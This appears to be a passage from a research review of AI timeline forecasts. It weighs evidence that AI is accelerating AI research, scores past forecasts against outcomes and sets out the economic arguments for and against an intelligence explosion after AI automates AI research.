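The methods overlap a great deal, so they amount to fewer than five independent pieces of evidence. Nearly all of them rely on data from one company, and several depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic's staff say about their own work. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, most of the forecast dates will be too early.

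The model's record is another reason for caution. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The February 2027 date therefore comes from a small and unusual fraction of the model's runs. If the model was wrong about something basic, there is no reason to trust the runs that happened to match. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

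A forecaster who had trusted the model in August should also have changed their forecast less. Suppose the chance of such a large effect was 4%, and METR was ten times as likely to publish its estimate if the effect was real than if it wasn't. The chance should then rise to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.96), or 29%. The forecasters evidently trust METR's evidence more than this, or trusted their own model less. Others were also surprised. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, so the report had some precedent.

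### Is AI the main cause?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why, if AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but had no part in the report and did not see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of it and only the algorithms have sped up, they must now be improving three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to have doubled. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they must be improving 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

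Better algorithms depend on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. Without extra computing power, tripling the rate takes nine times as much work, and doubling it takes four times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as research advances, so her final estimate is perhaps 10 times as much work. This is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. Cotra compares a tenfold increase to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside.

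Karthik Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, finds that hard to believe. He argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas, could explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but it did not rule out faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. If its experimental compute had grown at twice the usual rate, a model of Greenblatt's implies that progress would be 1.24 times as fast, even with no change in how much AI helps.

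He also questions the size of the speed-up that staff report. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, a trade few research managers would accept. These numbers fit a rule that a company needs four times as many people to work twice as fast. Under that rule, matching a sevenfold speed-up without AI would take 49 times the staff, so 2% of the researchers with AI would do as much as all of them without it.

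OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question about what they would give up to keep its newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this means each researcher works only about 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress is about 1.1 times as fast. He thinks the real effect is larger, but much smaller than the staff polls imply. The comparison with those polls is imperfect, because OpenAI's researchers work at a different company and were comparing two generations of AI, not AI with none.

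Tadepalli's explanation works much better if the acceleration is smaller than METR's main estimate. Multiplying his 1.24 for experimental compute by 1.12 for AI gives 1.39, almost exactly the figure METR obtained when it included other companies' models. To reach 2, AI would have to contribute about 1.6, close to what Lifland and colleagues assumed, or experimental compute would need to have grown much faster than in his example. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is still part of the cause of the acceleration.

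He also points to Google DeepMind, whose newest public models have caught up with those of its rivals, although its own data on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Catching up should have been difficult if AI assistance were already the decisive advantage. This is weaker evidence than the argument about computing power, because public models may not show how far apart the companies' internal models are.

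None of this bears directly on TED-AI, because METR studied how fast AI research is going, not whether a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would soon lead to AI that excels at everything else. Two facts could narrow the dispute about SAR: how fast Anthropic's experimental compute has grown since October 2025, and how many colleagues its researchers would give up to keep their best model. Anthropic already has these facts or could easily collect them.

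## How accurate have forecasts been, and why do they keep moving?

Since early 2025, most forecasts looking a year or two ahead have underestimated AI progress, especially in mathematics and programming. Forecasts of transformative AI are much harder to score because few of the predicted dates have passed. Many forecasters have still revised their dates, moving them earlier around the start of 2025, later over the rest of that year, and earlier again in 2026.

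### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the general public had expected far too little progress, and AI experts somewhat too little. Company leaders were the only group that mostly expected too much, and they were not far off. Events they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Several of the forecasts come from LEAP, which Todd joined as a panellist in August 2025.

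| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
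| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

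Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and because he did not know whether this would last, he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On a steady trend, a score takes about as long to double from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. If someone sees a score go from 2% to 4% in a year and expects two more points the next year, their forecasts will soon be far too low.

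AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these problems in September 2026. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of LEAP's experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, which is only about a 10% chance each year if spread evenly over 15 years.

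### How much depends on the choice of questions?

The Forecasting Research Institute wrote the LEAP questions before anyone knew the answers, so Todd could not have designed them to suit his conclusion. But the questions cover a narrow part of the subject. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks consist mostly of problems whose answers a computer can check. One unexpectedly effective training method could have pushed results on all three past the forecasts, so they count as closer to one surprise than three.

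Anyone who scores forecasts before their deadline will also find more that were too slow than too fast, because progress can exceed a forecast early but cannot fall short of it until the deadline passes. For example, Todd forecast that the leading AI companies would have annualised revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026. That may prove too high, but nobody could mark it wrong before the year is over.

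Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would not have a large effect on GDP or employment by now.

How accurate company leaders have been also depends on which of their statements count. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in late 2024 Elon Musk expected AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. That did not happen. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic in August 2025 as still expecting that developers could build "powerful AI" by the end of 2026.

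Todd's rule for leaders is that an event may take up to three times as long as they predict. That adds up to a year to a six-month forecast, but much more to a forecast of AGI. Applied to Demis Hassabis's "two to three years", the rule would give a range of 2028 to 2035.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament covered a wider range of subjects, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what AI achieved on four benchmarks, and specialists had given 24.6%. Superforecasters gave 2.3% to one of those achievements, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram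 in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend. This somewhat supports extrapolating from trends, though many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

### The AI Digest survey

In a survey by the website AI Digest around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of the year. They were much more bullish than LEAP's panel, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

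| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
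| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on benchmarks, and their errors went in both directions. Their FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than the one Todd made months later for the end of 2026. The timing helped them somewhat, because OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) shows that o3's 24% on FrontierMath was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who answered before the announcement.

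Their largest error was in forecasting revenue. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, but this explains only part of the error. They expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from the true starting figure, about $6.4 billion, would have given $22 billion, still well below the actual $30.4 billion.

LEAP's forecast for METR's time horizon went wrong in a more avoidable way. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. The horizon had doubled every four months since 2024, and at that rate it would reach 6.4 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast of six. Anthropic's Mythos took it past three hours within weeks. A single model caused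 that jump, so the experts' rate could still have been right for the months that followed, but they had little reason to choose it over the four-month rate.

### Researchers' milestones

In 2016 and again in 2022, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked both sets of answers against events up to 2023 and judged the 2016 forecasts "just right" overall. Researchers had put six milestones too early and six too late. They correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

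The 2022 forecasts were much worse, even though the respondents had six more years of evidence. Nine milestones arrived earlier than they expected and none later. For eight of the nine, they had given less than a 10% chance of the milestone arriving that early. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and reached five milestones that respondents had placed four to ten years away. They also expected AI to play poker at championship level in 2027, although it had already done so in 2019.

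Alexander thinks respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. In both surveys, they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten, and hard ones about fifty. The median milestone date moved three years later over the six years between the surveys. It would have moved six if respondents had given the same number of years each time. On this account, the 2016 forecasts were partly lucky, because some tasks happened to take about as long as sounded reasonable.

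The assessment of the 2016 forecasts also covers only the milestones that anyone could grade by 2023. Respondents in 2016 did not expect AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal until 2066, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Their forecasts now look good for tasks that were a few years away and very poor for the hardest intellectual work, which matters most for HLMI.

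### The swings of 2025 and 2026

The longest public record of individuals revising their forecasts comes from two members of the AI Futures Project. The table shows their median dates for AGI, by which they mean roughly Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

| When | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
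| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Reasoning models caused much of the optimism at the start of 2025. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, recalls that o3's results in December 2024 were far better than people had expected. That month Lifland moved his median from 2035 to 2032, partly because AI had scored higher on RE-Bench than he expected. In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to a later date. The AI Futures Project records that an argument about how much work would remain after AI mastered the benchmarks persuaded him.

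The optimism faded during 2025. The version of o3 that OpenAI released was less impressive than the demonstration had suggested. In June, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that companies were slow to adopt language models because it was hard to get humanlike work out of them, not because the companies were stubborn. He thought this was partly because the models did not keep learning on the job.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains why Ryan Greenblatt pushed back his AGI timeline in August of that year. METR's time horizon was doubling every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer term, but he had thought there was a fair chance of much faster growth, such as an eight-hour horizon by then. His probability that AI could fully automate AI research fell from 25% to 15% by the start of 2029, and only from 50% to 45%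 by the start of 2033.

Opinion changed again within months. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says he was finishing an episode on why timelines had got longer when they started getting shorter. The main cause was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which programmers found could work on substantial projects alone. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and thought they would need another decade, but two months later he compared them to a powerful alien tool.

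Developers had made no visible progress on the abilities that sceptics thought were missing, such as continual learning. Wiblin's explanation is that larger models and more training made errors rarer at each step, until delegating a long task was quicker than doing it. Small improvements can have this effect. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without error 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time does so 61% of the time.

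By July 2026 Wiblin counted five developments that pointed to earlier AGI, including the rapid growth in revenue and Anthropic's reports that AI was speeding up its research. He also withdrew an argument he had made in January for later dates. He had argued that AI was getting better largely by using more computing power on each answer, which would eventually make it more expensive than human labour. Redwood Research then found that the cost of successful AI runs on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of the human cost. Wiblin moved his dates earlier by about a year. In November, METR's report on Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to move theirs earlier again.

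### Does accuracy on benchmarks carry over to transformative AI?

Many forecasts of late AGI assumed that progress would soon stall. It did not, so people who expected it to continue deserve more trust on that point. A few of them have also done well on forecasts of more than a year. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a scenario for the next five years, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that he got nearly all of it right. Two of the errors it lists were events he predicted more than a year too late: American limits on chip exports to China, and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy.

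*AI 2027*, a later scenario by Kokotajlo's group, has also held up fairly well. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. It wrongly predicted that China would have merged its AI projects by then, and it was also wrong about how many Americans would name AI as a major concern. Still, Kokotajlo is famous partly because his 2021 scenario came true. People tend to overrate the skill of forecasters picked out after a success, because they forget the scenarios that failed.

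In the AI Digest results, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later, which suggests that accuracy in forecasting benchmarks is weak evidence of who is right about AGI. The two groups can expect similar benchmark results but disagree about what those results mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil. Erdil's long timelines in 2025 rested largely on the view that benchmarks are a poor guide to progress towards AGI.

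Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of one theory against another by the ratio of the evidence's probability under the first theory to its probability under the second. Suppose someone gives early AGI a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3. If believers in early AGI had given AI a 50% chance of reaching 40% on FrontierMath, and sceptics had given it 10%, the success multiplies the odds by five, to 5 to 3, or about 63%. If the sceptics had also said 50%, the odds would stay at 1 to 3.

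Forecasters would learn more from questions on which the two camps expect different answers, such as how much revenue AI will earn and whether it can do untidy real-world work. A person who thinks benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI is should have expected slow sales, but revenue was about double what even the bullish AI Digest forecasters expected. On real-world work, the evidence favours the sceptics. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm, managed by an AI, whose bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in its first two months. The AI ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that had no means of cooking them. In a simulated vending-machine business, the best models made about $10,000, while its designers think a good human player could make $60,000 or more. A year earlier the models had made only about $1,000, so they are improving, but Wiblin knows of no test that shows whether they are catching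 up with their own performance on tidier tasks.

In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Those views concerned how likely various catastrophes are, not when AGI will arrive. The result is still a further reason for caution, because people often assume that good short-term forecasters also have good long-term judgement.

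### Should forecasters have moved further already?

If you expect to give an earlier date next year, you should probably move your forecast earlier now. For a fixed event such as AGI by 2030, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities you might hold next year, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one. If there is a 70% chance that you will say 60% next year and a 30% chance that you will say 30%, you should say 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51% today.

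By this standard, a long run of revisions in one direction looks bad. Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all five would have gone in the same direction only one time in 16. The long shift towards earlier dates on Metaculus looks similar. In 2021 Lifland had deliberately leaned towards later dates because he thought people who work on AI safety are biased towards early ones.

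But a run like this can also come from sound reasoning. If AGI is close and the evidence for this arrives a little at a time, a careful forecaster will keep moving their estimate earlier without being able to predict the next revision. Extrapolating the revisions would also have failed badly. Lifland's median fell by 29 years in about four years, so another year at that rate would have put AGI in 2024, a year that had already ended. Instead, he raised his median by four years.

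Greenblatt's revision shows how a forecaster can move a long way without having made a mistake. Imagine that at the start of 2025 he gave a 25% chance to a burst of very fast progress, after which he would have put automation by 2029 at 55%, and that otherwise he would have said 15%. The average is 0.25 × 55% + 0.75 × 15% = 25%, which is what he actually said. When the burst did not come, he was right to drop to 15%. (The 25% chance of a burst and the 55% are invented for the example.)

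A small change of mind can also move a median date by decades. Someone who gives a 60% chance to AGI arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance to 2060 has a median of 2030. If they shift 15 percentage points from 2030 to 2060 after seeing new evidence, their median jumps by 30 years. Shifting 15 points the other way would leave it at 2030.

Some revisions do not reflect new evidence. One reader commenting on the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues first placed their own dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then decided after more careful thought that they were close to Lifland's. The reader conceded that these views were not very stable.

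A revision counts against forecasters if they could have predicted it from information that was already public. LEAP's experts could have predicted their next revision in April 2026, when they used a growth rate that was two years out of date. So could the researchers who gave nearly the same waiting times in 2022 as in 2016. Both groups should have revised their forecasts further. The case against Kokotajlo and Lifland is weaker because their dates have reversed direction twice since early 2025. If they have a consistent fault, it could just as easily be overreacting to the latest few months.

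Forecasters can guard against both faults by deciding in advance what would change their minds. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers did this. One wanted to see AI write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Another looked for AI that made researchers ten times as productive. Several watched METR's time horizon, and 40 hours was one of the lengths they mentioned. METR's latest estimate for public models is up to 27 hours, so at the recent pace these models would reach 40 hours in about two months.

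## Would AI that automates AI research soon be able to do most human work?

AI that could do all of AI research might learn to do most other intellectual work within a year or two, but only if it kept improving faster and faster without much human help. Forecasters call this an intelligence explosion. Among people who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2028, those who also expect an intelligence explosion would predict AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field by about 2030, while those who doubt it could still expect many jobs to remain beyond AI until the 2040s.

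### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The argument has four premises:

1. AI will become able to do AI research, including choosing experiments and working out what the results mean.
2. A company that has one such system can run many thousands of copies of it, which greatly increases research effort.
3. The extra effort improves AI quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and the improved AI then does even more research.
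4. AI that improves in this way also gets better at other work, from law to management.

Building chip factories and power stations takes years, so most of the debate concerns what AI could achieve with existing chips. In his discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, Ege Erdil described a scenario in which computing power is fixed and data is roughly fixed, apart from data that AI generates. In that scenario, AI would use both so much more efficiently that the world might get ten years of progress in six months.

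The conclusion is about what AI could do, not how soon employers would use it. It applies most directly to intellectual work, since manual jobs would also need capable robots.

### When would progress speed up?

Economists' models of research suggest a simple equation for the feedback loop:

growth rate of A = c × Lᵃ × A⁻ᵇ

Here A is the quality of the software, meaning how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do with it. L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra labour helps, and is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly good ideas run out. Doubling the labour multiplies the growth rate by 2ᵃ, and doubling software quality divides it by 2ᵇ.

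While people do the research, L depends on hiring. Once AI does it, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labour from the same chips, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to Aᵃ⁻ᵇ. Each doubling of A takes 2ᵇ⁻ᵃ times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if a exceeds b and slows down if b exceeds a.

The table uses b = 1 and an assumed first doubling time of four months. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as good.

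| a | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 23 months |
| 1 | The same | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 121 months |

When a is 1.2, A becomes infinite after 31 months in the equation. Physical limits would stop the growth long before that, but nobody knows how much software can improve before it reaches those limits.

A lower value of a doesn't rule out very fast progress, because automation could also cause a sudden jump in research labour. If a is 0.7 and the company's labour increases tenfold on the day it automates research, everything in the last row happens five times as fast, since 10⁰·⁷ is about 5. Ten doublings then take 24 months, almost the same as in the first row, although here progress slows throughout.

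Tom Davidson of Forethought estimates the returns to research as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. This number, usually written r, corresponds to a/b, so the loop accelerates if r is above 1. He started with an estimate of 1.4, doubled it to 2.8, and raised it to about 4 to include improvements made after a model's initial training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. He then reduced the estimate substantially, partly because past progress had relied on a growing supply of chips, and ended with a median of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The median implies an explosion, but much of the range does not.

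The estimate is so uncertain because researchers and chips have increased together. Suppose research labour has been growing 1.6-fold a year, computing power for research fourfold, and software quality 3.5-fold. If labour accounts for all of the software progress, each doubling of labour has produced 2.7 doublings of software quality. If it accounts for a third, each doubling of labour has produced 0.9. The loop would accelerate only if labour accounts for more than about 38% of past progress, and the historical totals alone are not enough to determine whether it does.

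Better measurements haven't moved the estimate clearly in either direction. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software has improved, and correcting this makes an explosion look more likely. But much of the measured gain may have come from a few innovations that help more as developers train larger models. If so, part of the apparent progress in software actually came from having more chips.

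### Would AI researchers run out of computing power?

Researchers test ideas by training models, and a million AI researchers would have to share the same chips. How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments.

In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, a formula from Ryan Greenblatt. With this formula, more labour always helps, however scarce chips become. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a less generous formula that economists often use when two inputs depend on each other:

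speed of progress = (½Lᵖ + ½Cᵖ)^(1/p)

L is labour and C is computing power, and both start at 1. When p is negative, a shortage of one input limits how much adding more of the other helps. With p at −0.2, even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about 30 times faster.

| Research labour, with the same chips | Speed-up, Greenblatt's formula | Speed-up, p = −0.2 |
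|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 2.8 times |
| 100 times | 13 times | 6 times |
| 100,000 times | 560 times | 20 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 times |

The two formulas give similar answers for a tenfold increase in labour but very different ones for the huge increases that an explosion would involve, so they are hard to tell apart using data from today's companies. The limit is also very sensitive to p. It would be 4 times if p were −0.5 and about 1,000 times if p were −0.1. Forethought quotes Epoch as saying it knows of no good estimate of p for AI research, so people borrow values from other industries.

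A thirtyfold speed-up would still be extraordinary, but it would fade. If b is 1, then once the software is 30 times as good, further improvement is 30 times as hard, and progress returns to its original pace. By then the software would have doubled nearly five times in the time that 1.4 doublings used to take. This burst of progress would not be an explosion, but it might be enough to get from a SAR to AI that matches experts in other fields.

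People who expect an explosion reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, the same chips can train ten times as many models of a given ability. Skilled AI researchers could also choose their experiments better. This works well for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but badly for the innovations Epoch AI describes, whose benefits appear mainly in large ones. If most important ideas are of that kind, a company with very efficient algorithms would still have to wait for time on its biggest machines.

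Tadepalli applies this kind of reasoning to Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR had attributed about 80% of that acceleration to AI, but the share falls below half if Anthropic increased its research computing power in proportion to the help its researchers got from AI. Anthropic hasn't published the figures, so Tadepalli infers this increase from the company's incentives.

According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, experts disagree wildly about whether such bottlenecks would stop the loop. A large AI company could learn a lot about this by giving randomly chosen research teams different amounts of computing power for a few months and comparing what they discover.

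### Could AI do all of AI research?

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80000_Hours, 2026) summarises an interview, published in August 2026, in which Toby Ord argued that an intelligence explosion is unlikely but credible. He thinks people confuse AI research with programming. Researchers also have to notice which conceptual problems matter and invent new approaches, which current systems haven't shown they can do. Ord thinks much depends on whether progress comes mostly from "hill climbing" (many small changes that each improve a score) or from rare ideas, such as connectionism (the use of networks of simple units that learn) and the idea that intelligence is a form of compression.

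Dwarkesh Patel came to the opposite conclusion after watching AI's progress in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that models could barely solve any high-school competition problems in 2024. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

Ord had pointed out that AI was proving statements that people had already formulated, and that there was little evidence it could ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this, but thinks it shows how much AI can achieve without those abilities. He also thinks they matter less in AI research, because AI companies mostly want a method that works, while mathematicians want understanding and often value a proof mainly for the theory it leads to. Millions of unimaginative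 attempts to improve a training method could therefore be worth far more than millions of proofs of random conjectures.

His main historical example is the transformer, published in 2017 and used in nearly all modern language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that someone could have invented it two years earlier, because others had already found the central technique, attention, and knew that it helped to process long sequences. A persistent system with knowledge of every neighbouring field might have combined these findings. This is some reason to think that fewer breakthroughs need rare insight than their reputation suggests. But an invention nearly always looks easier afterwards, and one example is weak evidence about ideas such as connectionism that changed what researchers were trying to build.

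Mathematics also has an advantage that AI research only partly shares: a computer can check a proof. Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, discusses, argued that most of the difficulty in making AGI lies in turning a vague goal into something measurable that a system can't cheat at. Patel suggested several measures that would apply to any kind of AI:

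- how well a model predicts text it has not seen
- how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game
- how many open mathematical problems it solves
- whether it can work out general relativity after training only on texts written before 1700

These measures are reasonable, but none is a complete guide. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. An automated researcher that judged its work only by text prediction would have seen almost no value in reinforcement learning, one of the biggest advances of the decade. It would need a varied set of measures, and people or other AI systems would have to keep adding new ones.

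### The gap between benchmarks and work inside the companies

Ramez Naam doubts that AI is nearly as close to automating research as benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based estimates for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

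The difference is even larger for the best models available on 1 September 2026. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. An AI that reliably finishes only 12-minute tasks can't run a research programme alone, because it needs a person to divide up the work and check it.

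If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a constant 33-fold gap between the two measures would delay forecasts by only about 18 months, or five doublings. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had extrapolated, so the gap is widening. If that continued, the benchmark trend would be a poor guide to when AI could take over research.

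Naam lists and answers three replies from critics. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) may be a bad measure for estimating the benchmark horizon. If so, the factor of 33 could change a lot, though 12 minutes would hardly become a day's work. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Naam had little data from Anthropic to test this, and he criticises the company for redacting so much of METR's report.

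The third reply is that some of the tasks may be impossible, which could make 80% reliability much harder to reach. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks as staff described them, AI would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If 21% were impossible, even a perfect system would fall short. A company could check by asking human researchers to attempt a sample of the tasks that AI failed. Without such a check, Naam's data are stronger evidence that today's AI needs close supervision than that its skills are growing slowly.

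### Would better AI research lead to better lawyers and managers?

Tadepalli thinks the most important disagreement is about the step from a SAR to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Many people with later timelines expect AI to automate AI research fairly soon but think progress in other fields will have to wait for data. A system can run thousands of machine-learning experiments in a day, but it would take much longer to find out which medical treatments prevent strokes or how clients react to a year of legal advice. Tadepalli finds this argument generally plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

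In his interview, Ord explains why the problem could be hard to avoid. An AI that learned to run a café by trial and error, the way models learn mathematics and programming, might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés.

Patel answers that researchers usually invent a learning method for one narrow purpose and then find that it works for many others. Researchers developed the transformer to improve translation, and models based on it now write programs and produce images. Developers first used reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code. On this view, an automated researcher needs to discover a method that learns medicine from much less experience, as a human student does, but does not need to learn medicine itself.

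He also investigated where better training data come from. He and a Princeton student compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples, work that an automated researcher could also do.

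This study partly answers the objection, since it suggests that AI could improve models' general knowledge without employing thousands of outside experts. But filtering cannot recover what nobody wrote down, which includes much of what a good manager or surgeon knows. Whether AI could do their jobs depends on whether better methods would let it learn from the few existing records or from a short period at work.

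Kokotajlo told Patel that once AI research is fully automated and accelerating, he expects weaknesses such as needing too much data to disappear fairly quickly, and AI to learn flexibly from any kind of experience. Mowshowitz also expects a SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI, because people can use it to build better systems. Neither has direct evidence for this step, since no SAR exists yet. A method that learned from as little experience as people do would probably be one of the rare ideas Ord has in mind.

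Even a superintelligent system might not be ready for senior jobs. Ord compares it to an exceptionally bright graduate who has never worked in an office. A partner in a law firm, by contrast, knows particular clients and has lived through disputes and recessions. Ord thinks the delay between superintelligence and competence at this level could be from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies could pool their experience, and simulations could replace some of it, but the copies couldn't gain experience of a real recession until one happened.

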